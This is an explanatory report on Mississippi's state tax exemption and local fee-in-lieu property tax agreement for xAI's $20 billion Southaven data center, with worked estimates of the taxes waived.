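# Mississippi's economic development deal for xAI's $20 billion Southaven data center

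## The announcement, the companies and the order of approvals

On 8 January 2026, Mississippi Governor Tate Reeves announced that xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company, would invest more than $20 billion in a data center in Southaven. Southaven is in DeSoto County, just south of Memphis, Tennessee. xAI uses its data centers to train and run its chatbot, Grok. The state exempted the project from several taxes, and the county and city agreed to reduce its property taxes.

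xAI did not plan to build from the ground up. As the Mississippi governor's office explained in *Tech leader xAI investing more than $20 billion in Southaven* (2026), the company had bought an existing building, was retrofitting it, and expected to start operations there in February. xAI named the site MACROHARDRR. SuperTalk, a Mississippi radio and news network, put the facility at more than 800,000 square feet and placed it on Stateline Road, just below the Tennessee line. The industry directory Baxtel, in its entry *xAI*, identifies the building as a former warehouse of the logistics company GXO, less than half a mile from the nearest of xAI's Memphis buildings.

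The governor's office also said that the new site would bring xAI's computing power to nearly 2 gigawatts, measured by the electricity its data centers can draw. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a big nuclear reactor. The figure covers xAI's whole cluster around Memphis, where the company already had one data center, Colossus, and was building a second, Colossus 2. Anthony Armstrong, xAI's chief financial officer, said at the announcement that the area would have about 2 gigawatts once everything was online, SuperTalk reported. Neither Armstrong nor the governor's office gave a figure for Southaven alone. In a prospectus of 1 June 2026, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), SpaceX put the combined computing power of Colossus and Colossus 2, including Southaven, at about 1.0 gigawatt.

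### The parties

Musk founded xAI in 2023. SpaceX, his rocket and satellite company, acquired it on 2 February 2026, less than four weeks after the Southaven announcement, so SpaceX's prospectus is now one of the better sources on the Southaven warehouse. In July 2026 xAI took the name SpaceXAI, as the Free Press Journal reported in *Elon Musk's xAI Rebrands To SpaceXAI, Unveils New Logo* (2026).

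A different company, MZX Tech LLC, appears in the Mississippi records. It is the xAI affiliate that owns the Southaven property and signed up for the tax agreements. *xAI buys Southaven property* (Bakken, 2025) traced the connection through county land records. MZX Tech is based in Wyoming, its listed address was a California location tied to another xAI affiliate, and its listed representative was Michael Liberatore, then xAI's chief financial officer.

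The Mississippi Development Authority (MDA), which recruits companies to Mississippi, is the main state agency involved. It certifies data centers for tax exemptions and gives final approval to the property tax agreements that counties and cities make with companies. Its executive director, Bill Cork, stood beside Reeves at the announcement.

### From the first purchase to the announcement

xAI's arrival in Southaven began with a power plant. In July 2025 MZX Tech bought 114 acres on Stanton Road, the site of a former Duke Energy generating station about a mile and a half from the Colossus 2 site in Memphis. A transmission line easement among the sale papers has the date 16 July, and Bakken reported the purchase two days later. The deed gives a price of ten dollars, which some early coverage took at face value. SuperTalk corrected its own story to explain that the ten dollars is a placeholder,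 since Mississippi does not put real sale prices on the public record. What xAI paid is therefore unknown. An earlier buyer, KGen Partners, paid $475 million in 2004, but that is a poor guide to the value of a site where nobody was generating power by 2025.

On 1 August 2025, DeSoto County News published a statement by Mayor Darren Musselwhite that xAI would refit the plant to supply its AI operations (*Musselwhite comments on xAI expanding operations to Southaven*, 2025). xAI had already put several billion dollars into Memphis, and the newspaper reported that investment in Southaven would reach a similar level. Five months later, Reeves announced a much larger figure.

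On 30 December 2025, Musk wrote on X, xAI's social network, that the company had bought a third building, which would take its computing power to almost 2 gigawatts. The post did not include an investment figure or a location, according to *Musk's xAI to invest over $20 billion in Mississippi data center* (Shah, 2026). The same day, the technology publication The Information reported from property records that the building was in Southaven, next to Colossus 2, and Bloomberg repeated this in *Musk's xAI Buys Building to Expand 'Colossus' Data Center* (2025).

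That morning, in a conference room in Jackson, the MDA had approved both of the project's tax agreements. The Mississippi Development Authority's *Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) contain two conflicting dates. The heading and Cork's certification at the end are dated January 13th, 2025, but the text records a meeting that came to order at 9:30 a.m. on December 30th, 2025. The January 2025 date cannot be right, because the board began by approving minutes from December 9th, 2025. The Mississippi Development Authority's *Board Meeting Agenda* (2025), dated December 30th, 2025, also lists the same fifteen items in the same order. Most likely, Cork certified the minutes on January 13th, 2026, and whoever typed them put the old year. If so, the approvals came nine days before the announcement and the certification came five days after it.

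Two of the fifteen agenda items concern MZX Tech. Item 7, the property tax agreement with DeSoto County and Southaven, is listed for "final approval", which implies that the county and city had already consented. Item 10 is the performance agreement, which sets out what a certified data center must do to keep its state tax exemption.

Neither document mentions xAI or Musk, and neither gives a dollar amount for the two agreements, although other items on the same list have one, including a film rebate of at most $113,497. The value of a tax exemption depends on what the company later buys, so the MDA could not have known it exactly. Still, a member of the public who read the agenda that morning would have needed to recognize the name MZX Tech to see that the agency was about to approve tax breaks for a project of this size.

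When the approvals came, xAI already owned the power plant site and, by Musk's account, had also bought the building. The tax breaks may still have influenced the company's choice, because companies commonly negotiate such terms well before an agency signs them, and the exemption was already in state law for any data center that qualified.

### The parts of the deal

The state's data center exemption frees certified data centers from state sales, use, income and franchise taxes for ten years. Under a fee-in-lieu agreement, MZX Tech pays the county and city a reduced fee instead of the normal property tax. By law, the fee must be at least one-third of that tax. The third part of the deal, which the governor's office left out of its release, is the power plant's financing, which involves industrial revenue bonds. A public body issues these bonds for a private project, and the company repays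 them, not taxpayers.

All of these are standing programs open to other companies, and the legislature passed no law for xAI. Cork told reporters at the time that xAI had not asked for special tax treatment and was using the same incentives as other data centers in the state, according to the Magnolia Tribune. The MDA's list for 30 December supports his statement. At the same meeting, the agency approved fee-in-lieu agreements for ADP Rankin Data Hub in Brandon and Leaf River Energy Center in Smith County, both under the same paragraph of the state code as MZX Tech's agreement.

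Mississippi handled Amazon's data centers differently. In 2024 the legislature met in special session and passed incentives for Amazon's first data centers in the state, in Madison County, as DeSoto County News reported in *Amazon Web Services plans to invest $10 billion in Mississippi*. When Amazon later chose Vicksburg for another project, the state made the same legislation available, according to the Mississippi governor's office.

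Lawmakers therefore voted on Amazon's package but never on xAI's. They had already set the terms of the data center exemption for any company that qualified, so the MDA only had to certify xAI and approve the contracts. Cork's remark is accurate about the form of the incentives but doesn't address their size. The same exemption is worth far more to a company that buys billions of dollars' worth of chips than to one that buys a few racks of servers.

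### The record claim

Reeves called the project the largest in Mississippi's history and said at the announcement that it was twice the size of the previous largest. He was comparing it with Amazon's 2024 project, which he had also introduced as a record. Amazon has announced more since then.

| Announced | Company and place | Planned investment | Amazon's total to date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
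| 2024 | Amazon, Madison County | at least $10 billion | $10 billion |
| November 2025 | Amazon, Vicksburg | $3 billion | $13 billion |
| January 2026 | xAI, Southaven | more than $20 billion | $13 billion |
| April 2026 | Amazon, Madison County and Clinton | $12 billion | $25 billion |

The claim was correct when it was made. xAI's $20 billion was double the figure for Amazon's first project and well above the total for Amazon's two projects. The claim held for three months, until the Mississippi governor's office announced on 9 April 2026, in *Amazon continues Mississippi expansion* (2026), that Amazon would add $12 billion, bringing its plans for the state to $25 billion. Amazon now describes its first Madison County campus as the largest investment in the state's history "at the time".

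Whether xAI still holds the record depends on what counts as one project. Amazon's new money includes $11 billion for its existing operations in Madison County, which brings its plans in that county alone to at least $21 billion. That is too close to xAI's "more than $20 billion" to rank the two. If each announcement counts separately, xAI's remains the largest in the table. If each company's investments are added together, Amazon passed xAI's January figure in April, but a fair total for xAI would have to include two further Southaven sites. Harress (2026) reported in November, in *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven*, that Musk had announced them.

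All of these sums are planned capital investment. Amazon's project was clearly the larger by expected jobs, with at least 1,000 promised for its first $10 billion, while Reeves spoke of "hundreds" of permanent jobs in Southaven.

### What the $20 billion covers

The governor's office did not break down Reeves's $20 billion figure into spending on the building, the computer chips and the power plant, or say whether it includes the plant. AP quoted a line on environmental responsibility from a fact sheet linked in the office's release, but its report doesn't break down the figure either. SuperTalk said only that the money would go to a data center and "additional computing infrastructure". Shah cited a Bloomberg report that xAI had spent $7.8 billion in cash in the first nine months of 2025. The Southaven figure is more than two and a half times that.

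A rough idea of the split is possible from industry averages. In its prospectus SpaceX cited an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that AI companies typically spend about 30% of the cost of a new data center on construction and about 70% on processors and other computing equipment. Applied to $20 billion, that would mean:

- construction: 0.30 × $20 billion = $6 billion
- chips and equipment: 0.70 × $20 billion = $14 billion

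The share for chips is probably higher than the estimate, because the estimate is for companies with no particular advantage in building costs. xAI reused a warehouse, and SpaceX says it built Colossus 2 for considerably less per megawatt than the industry norm. Including the power plant in the $20 billion would lower the share.

The division matters to the public because property tax is based on value, and a building keeps much of its value for decades while AI chips lose theirs within a few years. The sales tax at stake is mostly on the chips. AP judged that the sales tax saving would probably be substantial and asked the MDA how much revenue the state would give up in total, but the agency did not immediately answer.

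### The start of operations

xAI appears to have kept to its schedule. The trade publication CNR, in *1.2-Gig Musk Data Center Rises in Southhaven, Mississippi*, reported that workers finished the first phase of MACROHARDRR and that it began operating in February 2026. No second source confirms the month. It would be a very fast conversion even by xAI's standards, since Baxtel dates the purchase of the building to December 2025, which leaves three months at most. SpaceX gives 91 days for the first cluster of computers at Colossus 2 and 122 days for the first at Colossus, against about two years for a typical new data center of 100 megawatts. Either the first phase in Southaven was a modest one or work in the building began before the sale closed.

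By the summer the site was clearly running. SpaceX's June prospectus lists Stateline Road in Southaven among the data center sites the company operates. The listing includes the site as part of Colossus 2 and does not use the name MACROHARDRR.

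## The state tax exemption

The data center exemption frees xAI from certain taxes but does not give it any cash. The exemption's value depends mainly on how much equipment the company buys, and much less on its profits and capital.

### From application to exemption

Under *Miss. Code § 57-113-23* (2010), a company must apply to the MDA before it builds or acquires the buildings for its data center. The application must describe the site and give the proposed number of jobs and the time the company needs to meet its commitments. It must also include evidence of the expertise of the people behind the project and a two-year business plan with projected financial statements.

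By Musk's account, xAI had already bought the warehouse when the MDA approved MZX Tech's performance agreement on 30 December 2025. That does not in itself breach the law, which sets a deadline for applying but none for the agency's decision. MZX Tech met the deadline if it applied before it acquired the warehouse.

Once the MDA approves an application, it issues a certification recording the deadline for the company to meet all its commitments. The ten-year exemption runs from that certification, according to section 57-113-25 in LegalFix's *Certification of eligibility for tax exemption; term of exemption; nontransferability of exemption* (2019). The company must also sign a performance agreement with recapture terms, and it needs the MDA's consent to transfer the exemption. It may claim the exemption only while it complies fully with state and local tax laws.

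The MDA then sends the certification to the Mississippi Department of Revenue, which writes the detailed rules and puts the exemption into effect.

If the MDA certified MZX Tech when it approved the agreement, the exemption will last until about the end of 2035. After that, xAI would have to pay sales tax on chips it buys for Southaven, unless the MDA had certified a later expansion.

### What the state waives

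The exemption covers four things, which the definition of "state tax" in FindLaw's *Mississippi Code Title 57. Planning, Research and Development § 57-113-21* (2025) sets out:

- sales and use tax on building materials and equipment for the construction or expansion of certified facilities, whether the company buys or leases them
- sales and use tax on replacement hardware, software and other technology that the company buys to operate the data center
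- income tax on what the certified company earns
- franchise tax, a yearly tax on the capital a company uses in the state, which it owes whether or not it makes a profit

Mississippi charges use tax, in place of sales tax, on goods that a company buys elsewhere and brings into the state. Without it, a buyer could avoid sales tax by ordering from another state. Much of xAI's saving probably comes from the use tax exemption, since most makers of AI chips and servers are outside Mississippi.

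The exemption for construction and expansion applies to a "purchase or lease", but the exemption for replacements applies only to a "purchase". Mississippi taxes equipment rentals at the same rate as sales. At a 7% rate, a company that leased its first chips for $1 billion a year would save $70 million a year through the exemption. If it later leased the replacements instead of buying them, it might owe the tax, unless the state treated the new chips as part of an expansion.

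A smaller ambiguity concerns the first set of chips. They are not replacements, so they have to qualify as "equipment for initial construction". That phrase could mean only the equipment built into a building, such as its cooling and wiring, but officials and reporters read it more broadly. *What incentives are available to data centers in Mississippi?* (Katherine Lin, Mississippi Today, 2026) describes the exemption as covering equipment that a data center needs to operate. The calculations below use the broader reading.

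The state's definition of this program does not include a property tax exemption. Data centers get their property tax reductions from counties and cities, through fee-in-lieu agreements. Lin, however, quoted Kasia Tarczynska, an analyst at Good Jobs First, a research group that tracks business subsidies, as saying that the program also exempts companies from property tax.

The definition doesn't list electricity either, but whether data centers owe tax on it is less clear. The state's sales tax on electricity is 7% for commercial users and zero for industrial ones, so a data center's rate depends on how the state classifies it. *Mississippi Amends and Creates Data Center Exemptions* (2019), from the Sales Tax Institute, a tax training company, reported that the legislature had widened a separate exemption for utilities that data centers buy, including natural gas used to generate electricity.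 That might cover the fuel for xAI's power plant. But the Senate has since passed two bills that would have added electricity to the data center exemption, which suggests that some data centers still owed tax on their power.

The governor's office mentioned only the sales and use tax exemption when it announced the Southaven project, but the Associated Press reported that the state would waive all sales, corporate income and franchise taxes on the development. AP's account matches the statute, which gives a certified company all of these exemptions. The MDA's earlier deal with Compass Datacenters, a Dallas developer planning a $10 billion campus in Meridian, also supports this account. The trade magazine Site Selection reported that the Compass deal included ten-year income and franchise tax exemptions as well as the sales and use tax exemption. The governor's release therefore left out the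 income and franchise tax exemptions, though the sales and use tax exemption accounts for most of the money.

### The sales tax saving

Mississippi's general sales tax rate is 7%, as the Mississippi Department of Revenue's *Sales Tax Rates* confirms. For every $10 billion of exempt equipment, the saving is:

$10 billion × 0.07 = $700 million

The state's reduced rate of 1.5% for manufacturing machinery probably doesn't apply to the data center's chips. A data center stores and processes data rather than making goods, and the department's list has no reduced rate for servers or computer chips and includes software at 7%. If the 1.5% rate did apply, the saving from the exemption on $10 billion of chips would fall to $150 million. A manufacturer with no special exemption would owe that amount on $10 billion of machinery, while a certified data center owes nothing on its chips.

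Mississippi taxes construction differently, charging 3.5% of the total price on most commercial building contracts above $10,000. If xAI bought its own building materials, the normal rate on them would be 7%, but a company converting a warehouse on this scale would normally hire contractors. The exemption covers taxes on the data center company, and the definition does not make clear whether it also covers a tax on the contractor's receipts. The table assumes it does. If it doesn't, only the equipment column applies.

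| Share of the $20 billion spent on chips and equipment | Tax waived on equipment, at 7% | Tax waived on construction, at 3.5% | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% ($10 billion) | $700 million | $350 million | $1.05 billion |
| 70% ($14 billion) | $980 million | $210 million | $1.19 billion |
| 80% ($16 billion) | $1.12 billion | $140 million | $1.26 billion |
| 90% ($18 billion) | $1.26 billion | $70 million | $1.33 billion |

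The 70% row uses the industry average that SpaceX cited in its prospectus. How xAI divides its $20 billion is uncertain, but the total saving varies by less than $300 million across the table, because each $1 billion shifted from construction to chips adds only $35 million. The first round of spending saves the company somewhat more than $1 billion, unless a large part of it goes to things that Mississippi does not tax in this way, such as the land and the existing building.

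Replacement matters far more, because servers are usually a data center's most expensive equipment and, as Lin noted, operators have to replace them every few years. The next table covers $14 billion of equipment bought in early 2026, assuming that xAI replaces all of it at the same cost each time and that the exemption ends at the end of 2035.

| How often xAI replaces its equipment | Years of replacement within the exemption | Total exempt equipment | Sales tax waived |
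| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never | none | $14 billion | $980 million |
| Every five years | 2031 | $28 billion | $1.96 billion |
| Every four years | 2030, 2034 | $42 billion | $2.94 billion |
| Every three years | 2029, 2032, 2035 | $56 billion | $3.92 billion |

These are illustrations, not forecasts. xAI could keep old chips running alongside new ones, replace only some of them, or spend more each time on better chips. But even one full replacement doubles the sum, and that later spending need not be part of the $20 billion Reeves announced.

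The fixed end date also gives the company a reason to buy early. On a five-year cycle, the second replacement would come in 2036, just after the exemption runs out. xAI would save $980 million by moving a $14 billion order forward a few months.

Further growth in Southaven would increase all of these figures. Harress reported in November 2026 that the wider development should eventually include six data centers. If the MDA certifies the new buildings as expansions or separate projects, each additional $10 billion of equipment would save another $700 million in taxes.

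Mississippi has also had general sales tax exemptions for construction and expansion, which the state Senate voted to end for new purchases in 2025 through Harkins and Parker's *Senate Bill 3169*. To the extent that xAI could have used one of those instead, the data center exemption saves it less than the tables show. The tables measure the tax that xAI avoids, which equals the state's loss only if the company would have come to Southaven without the exemption.

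### Income tax and franchise tax

The income tax exemption may be worth little to xAI for years. A company owes income tax on its taxable profit, which is roughly its revenue minus its costs, including a yearly deduction for the falling value of its equipment. For a data center full of new chips, that deduction is very large. xAI was also spending billions in cash before the Southaven announcement. Not all of that spending counts as an immediate taxable loss, because some of it buys equipment that the company deducts over time. Still, a company in this position is unlikely to have much profit for Mississippi to tax, so it would probably owe little income tax even without the exemption.

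Mississippi's top corporate income tax rate is 5%, so the certified company would need $14 billion of taxable profit in the state to save $700 million from the income tax exemption. It saves the same amount in sales tax on $10 billion of chips.

That could change before 2036. If AI becomes very profitable, the exemption will cover everything the certified company earns. Even then, it might save less than it appears to, because companies can generally deduct earlier losses from later profits and so pay little tax in their first profitable years anyway. The exemption also belongs to the certified company, and MZX Tech is the affiliate that signed the agreement. How much income it covers will depend partly on how xAI divides its earnings between MZX Tech and the rest of the group. For example, if MZX Tech owns the building and rents it to another affiliate, its income is the rent, not the revenue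 from Grok.

The franchise tax exemption has a different weakness. A company without profit would still owe this tax, so the waiver has some value from the first year. But the legislature decided in 2016 to phase the tax out, and the rate has fallen almost to nothing. It is $0.50 for every $1,000 of capital in 2026 and $0.25 in 2027, and the tax disappears in 2028. If all $20 billion counted as taxable capital from the start, the saving would be:

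- 2026: $20 billion × 0.0005 = $10 million
- 2027: $20 billion × 0.00025 = $5 million
- from 2028: nothing

The exemption is worth at most $15 million in total, since xAI will not have spent the full $20 billion by 2026 and borrowed money may not count as capital. That is about 1% of the sales tax on $20 billion of equipment. The exemption will have no effect in the last eight of its ten years because the tax will no longer exist.

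### The program's age

Mississippi's legislature created the data center incentive program in 2010, according to the history note to *Miss. Code § 57-113-21* (2010), although AP described the tax breaks as incentives the state passed in 2024. The Mississippi Department of Revenue's *Mississippi Tax Incentives, Exemptions and Credits* (2013) already listed a sales tax exemption for data centers.

Senate Bill 2271, which took effect on 1 July 2019, set the present thresholds. It lowered the minimum investment from $50 million to $20 million and relaxed the job and salary requirements. A House bill with the same thresholds, Smith's *House Bill 1429* (2019), failed that year. According to Lin, legislators said at the time that the MDA had asked for the change and that the state needed it to attract more data centers. The agency did not tell her why it wanted the change.

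According to the Sales Tax Institute, the 2019 law also set the ten-year limit, where no limit had been stated before, and added the income and franchise tax exemptions. Lin covers only the thresholds, so this report relies on the institute's summary for the other changes.

AP's date probably comes from Amazon's separate 2024 package, Senate Bill 2001, which is in some ways more generous. It includes $44 million in state appropriations, mostly for workforce development, a $215 million loan to Madison County for infrastructure, and a permanent sales and use tax exemption on equipment, whereas xAI's lasts ten years. It also has stricter requirements, since a company must invest at least $10 billion and create 1,000 jobs. xAI meets the investment requirement but has not promised that many jobs.

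When lawmakers last changed the terms, in 2019, they were thinking of projects worth tens of millions of dollars. xAI's planned investment is a thousand times the minimum. Tarczynska told Lin that the state had designed the program "for an industry that doesn't exist anymore". That fairly describes the threshold, which excludes few projects. But the lack of an upper limit on the exemption is just as important, and xAI would have qualified even with a higher minimum.

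### Attempts to change it

Senator Josh Harkins, the Republican who chairs the Senate Finance Committee, has twice tried to rewrite the program. His *Senate Bill 3106* (2024) would have raised the minimums to $500 million in investment and 50 jobs, and extended the exemption to tax on electricity. It passed the Senate but died in committee on 16 April 2024.

A year later he tried again with *Senate Bill 3168* (2025), which would have set the minimums at $250 million and 35 jobs, excluded cryptocurrency mining, and removed the income tax exemption. In return, a data center that met the new minimums could have received up to two ten-year extensions for later expansions of at least $100 million, and replacing hardware would have counted as an expansion. This bill also passed the Senate but died in committee on 18 March 2025, according to BillTrack50's *MS SB3168* (2025).

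| | Before July 2019 | Current law | SB 3106 (failed) | SB 3168 (failed) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum investment | $50 million | $20 million | $500 million | $250 million |
| Minimum new jobs | 50 | 20 | 50 | 35 |
| Average salary, as a share of the state average | 150% | 125% | 125% | 125% |
| Income tax exemption | no, per the Sales Tax Institute | yes | yes | no |
| Electricity added to the exemption | no | no | yes | yes |
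| Length | no stated limit, per the Sales Tax Institute | 10 years | 10 years | 10 years, with up to two 10-year extensions |

Both bills set higher minimums, but the 2025 bill would have been far more generous to a company of xAI's size. It would have removed an income tax exemption of doubtful value but extended the sales tax exemption by up to 20 years. If xAI replaced $14 billion of equipment every five years, a 30-year exemption would cover six rounds of purchases instead of two, and the waived tax would rise from $1.96 billion to $5.88 billion.

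Harkins said the bill was meant to allow longer exemptions. The Clarke County Tribune reported that he told the committee other states give data centers 30 or 40 years, while "our constitution doesn't allow us to go past ten years". The extensions look like a way around that limit. His reading of the constitution seems to conflict with Amazon's exemption, which Lin describes as permanent. Another Republican on the committee, Joey Fillingane, asked whether electricity supply was the real obstacle for data centers and whether the bill would give away revenue unnecessarily. Harkins conceded that power was a big factor in their decisions but said the sales tax was one too.

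Both bills ended with a clause that would make them expire the day before they took effect. Mississippi legislators use such clauses to ensure that a bill cannot become law until the two chambers have negotiated over it again. Senators who voted for the bills were therefore supporting further work on the idea, but not necessarily the exact terms.

The legislature considered data center bills again in 2026 but did not change this exemption. House Bill 4045 would have ended a separate income tax exemption, in section 27-7-30 of the code, for certain data center projects after 2026. It died on 25 February, according to BillTrack50's *HB4045* (2026). Representative Trey Lamar's House Bill 1635 would have moved part of the local property tax revenue from very large projects into a state fund. Lamar let it die without a vote and told reporters to "stay tuned", according to Lin in *Mississippi Marketplace*.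 When Lin surveyed the incentives in July, the 2019 thresholds still applied, and many state leaders said the system worked well.

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker paused his state's data center incentives in June 2026, and Texas Governor Greg Abbott suggested repealing his state's sales tax exemption for data centers. Mississippi's exemption is a very common incentive. Lin reported that 38 states offer data centers direct tax incentives, and that all 38 exempt at least some computing equipment from sales tax.

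### The missing cost estimate

Mississippi does not appear to have published any estimate of what xAI's exemption will cost. The MDA had no immediate answer for AP in January 2026, and six months later Lin's survey had official revenue figures for Amazon but none for xAI.

The state economist's office estimated that Amazon's initial investment would bring in $41.3 million in state revenue during construction and $153.7 million over the first 15 years of operation. These estimates do not measure how much tax the state has agreed to waive.

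Georgia's state auditors calculated that its data center exemption cost the state $474.2 million in the 2025 fiscal year. xAI would save about twice that on a $14 billion equipment purchase in Mississippi, though it may spread the purchase over more than one year.

The MDA should be able to make a rough estimate for the first two years without knowing everything xAI will buy, because every applicant must give it a two-year business plan with projected financial statements. The agency would need only the planned spending on taxable equipment and materials and the tax rates that the Department of Revenue publishes.

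## The local property tax agreement

Property tax goes to counties, cities and schools. Lin cites a Mississippi State University Extension estimate that it makes up 75% of a typical county's revenue. xAI's reduced fee in Southaven depends on the percentage in the company's contract, the county tax assessor's valuation of the property, and the local tax rate, but only the tax rate is public.

### How a fee-in-lieu agreement works

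Section 27-31-104 of the Mississippi Code, which FindLaw reproduces, lets a county's board of supervisors and a city's governing body grant a reduced fee to a private company that invests at least $60 million. xAI plans to invest more than 300 times that. The company negotiates a written agreement with the county and city, which takes effect once they have signed it and the MDA has approved it. The agreement also binds future supervisors and aldermen, so electing new local leaders does not end the discount.

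The Mississippi Development Authority's minutes list the parties to the agreement as MZX Tech, DeSoto County, the City of Southaven, and the county's tax assessor and tax collector. The school district is not a party. Under the statute, the board of supervisors signs on behalf of the county's schools, so it can agree to reduce what they would receive from a project even if the school board does not sign.

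The Mississippi Attorney General's Office advised in January 2022 that the MDA may check only whether a fee-in-lieu agreement complies with the statute. Its opinion, *Miss. Code Ann. § 27-31-46 and Fee-in-lieu of Ad Valorem Taxes* (2022), answered questions from Tunica County about a proposed renewable energy project. The MDA's approval of MZX Tech's agreement is therefore good evidence that the fee meets the legal minimum, but it doesn't show that anyone at the state level thought the county and city had struck a good bargain.

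The minimum, one-third of the normal property tax, also applies to school taxes. Some renewable energy projects with agreements signed before July 2026 had a lower minimum of one-tenth, but a data center does not qualify for it.

The parties can write the fee as a fraction of the normal tax or as a dollar amount. A fractional fee changes every year with the tax rate and the value of the property. With a dollar amount, the company pays that amount or one-third of the current year's normal tax, whichever is higher, so it cannot keep a small fixed payment after filling the building with expensive equipment. The choice matters even more when the equipment is losing value, as the worked example below shows.

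The statute also guarantees the schools a minimum share of the fee. The supervisors and aldermen may decide how to divide it, but the schools' share must at least match their part of the tax rate. If school taxes make up 40% of a county's levy, for example, the schools get at least 40% of the county's part of the fee. The guarantee does not make up for the discount, so a fee set at one-third of the usual tax cuts the schools' income from the property by two-thirds, as it does for other recipients.

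An agreement can cover the site's land, buildings, and equipment of any kind except road vehicles. It can also cover equipment that the company leases, and the equipment's owner then gets the discount automatically. This is broader than the state's sales tax exemption, which covers replacement hardware only if the company buys it. If a finance company owned some of the chips in Southaven and leased them to xAI, the reduced property tax could apply to them.

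The law allows, but does not require, the contract to include terms that reduce, suspend or end the discount if the project stops operating for 12 months or longer, or for other reasons the parties agree on.

### The ten-year and thirty-year limits

An agreement can last up to 30 years from the date the reduced fee begins, but no single parcel of land, building improvement or piece of equipment can receive the discount for more than ten years.

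The ten-year limit matches one in section 182 of the Mississippi Constitution. That section provides that the power to tax corporations "shall never be surrendered or abridged by any contract or grant", but it lets the legislature exempt "manufactures and other new enterprises of public utility" for up to ten years each, and for up to ten more years for each addition or expansion. A one-third fee effectively exempts the company from the other two-thirds of the tax, so a discount with no time limit would be hard to reconcile with this rule. The section 182 limit is probably the one Senator Harkins mentioned to his committee.

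The ten-year limit matters for a car factory because presses and assembly lines can run for decades, so the company eventually pays the full tax on them. AI servers rarely last that long. If xAI installs a server in 2026 and replaces it in 2031, the replacement counts as new equipment and can start its own ten-year period, as can the next replacement in 2036. As long as the 30-year agreement is running and covers new equipment, xAI can avoid ever paying the full tax on its servers by replacing them within ten years.

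If the building's discount begins in 2026, however, xAI will owe the normal tax from 2036 on the building and on any cooling or electrical equipment still in use by then.

The local discount could therefore last much longer than the state exemption. xAI might have to pay the 7% sales tax on chips it buys in 2040 but still owe only a reduced property tax on them.

It is unclear whether replacement equipment qualifies for a new ten-year period under section 182, which allows one for "additions" and "expansions" but does not mention replacements. A faster server in an old rack arguably expands the data center, but a court could see it as a substitute for the old server. Harkins's failed 2025 bill on the state exemption would have counted replacement hardware as an expansion. Section 27-31-104 has no such provision and applies the ten years item by item. The attorney general's office left county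 supervisors to decide whether a project falls under section 182 at all, because that depends on the facts of the project.

### What $1 billion of equipment would pay

Mississippi taxes business property on 15% of its market value, a portion called the assessed value. Local governments apply a tax rate in mills to that value. The Daily Memphian explains that one mill is $1 of tax for every $1,000 of assessed value.

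A company in Southaven pays the combined property tax rates of several local bodies. For the 2026 fiscal year, the rates for the county, its schools and Northwest Mississippi Community College came to 80.74 mills, according to DeSoto County News' *DeSoto Supervisors Approve FY 26 Budget With Millage Reduction*. The city's rate was 40.45 mills, according to the same outlet's *Southaven Aldermen Approve $121M Budget, Cut Property Tax Millage Rate*. The total is 121.19 mills, or 0.12119. Southaven left its city rate unchanged for the 2027 fiscal year.

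For $1 billion of new equipment:

- assessed value: $1 billion × 0.15 = $150 million
- normal tax: $150 million × 0.12119 = $18,178,500
- fee at the one-third floor: $18,178,500 ÷ 3 = $6,059,500

If the fee follows the tax rates, the local governments would divide it like this:

| Recipient | Tax rate (mills) | Normal tax on $1 billion | One-third fee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| City of Southaven | 40.45 | $6,067,500 | $2,022,500 |
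| DeSoto County | 34.25 | $5,137,500 | $1,712,500 |
| County schools and community college | 46.49 | $6,973,500 | $2,324,500 |
| Total | 121.19 | $18,178,500 | $6,059,500 |

These figures are for the first year, when the equipment is new. The assessor revalues property every year, and the fee falls as the equipment ages. The next table assumes that the equipment loses a fifth of its original value each year and that tax rates stay the same. The county's actual valuation schedule may reduce the equipment's value faster or more slowly.

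| Year | Value of the equipment | Normal tax | One-third fee | City | County | Schools and college |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $1 billion | $18.18 million | $6.06 million | $2.02 million | $1.71 million | $2.32 million |
| 2 | $800 million | $14.54 million | $4.85 million | $1.62 million | $1.37 million | $1.86 million |
| 3 | $600 million | $10.91 million | $3.64 million | $1.21 million | $1.03 million | $1.39 million |
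| 4 | $400 million | $7.27 million | $2.42 million | $0.81 million | $0.69 million | $0.93 million |
| 5 | $200 million | $3.64 million | $1.21 million | $0.40 million | $0.34 million | $0.46 million |
| Total | | $54.54 million | $18.18 million | $6.07 million | $5.14 million | $6.97 million |

Over five years the company pays $18.18 million in fees, equal to one year of normal tax on the equipment when new, and saves $36.36 million in property tax. The state's sales tax exemption saves it $70 million on the same purchase, so on these assumptions the state gives up about twice as much as the local governments.

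For property that loses value this quickly, whether the fee is a fixed dollar amount or a percentage of the normal tax can matter as much as the percentage itself. Suppose the agreement fixed the fee for this equipment at $6 million a year. xAI would pay $6.06 million in the first year, because one-third of the normal tax is slightly higher than the fixed sum, and $6 million in each of the next four years. The total would be about $30 million instead of $18 million.

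The benefit of renewing the discount with each generation of servers builds up over time. If xAI replaced this equipment every five years at the same cost, six generations would fit into a 30-year agreement:

- normal tax over 30 years: 6 × $54.54 million = about $327 million
- one-third fee: 6 × $18.18 million = about $109 million
- saving: about $218 million

If the discount ended for the whole site after ten years, it would cover only two generations of servers and save about $73 million. The item-by-item rule triples the saving on servers but doesn't change the saving on the building, which gets ten years either way.

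Even the reduced fee could be large for the local governments. At the industry average given earlier, $14 billion of the $20 billion would go to chips and equipment. If the assessor valued all of that at cost in one year, the minimum fee would be about $85 million. Southaven would get about $28 million, or 23% of the $121.24 million budget it adopted for fiscal year 2026. The schools and the college would get about $33 million. For comparison, the school board asked for $119.8 million in local taxes for 2025–26, according to DeSoto County News' *DeSoto County School Board votes to lower millage* (2025).

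On the same assumptions, the $85 million would shrink to $17 million by the fifth year if xAI replaced none of its servers. A city that used the first year's money to hire police officers would have trouble paying them by then. xAI could soften the decline by replacing its servers in stages, but local officials can't control when it buys them.

Part of xAI's payments could reach residents as lower tax rates rather than go into bigger budgets. The school board requests a dollar amount, and the tax rate needed to raise it depends on how much taxable property there is. In 2025, after a countywide reassessment, the board kept its request almost level and its rate fell by about 10 mills.

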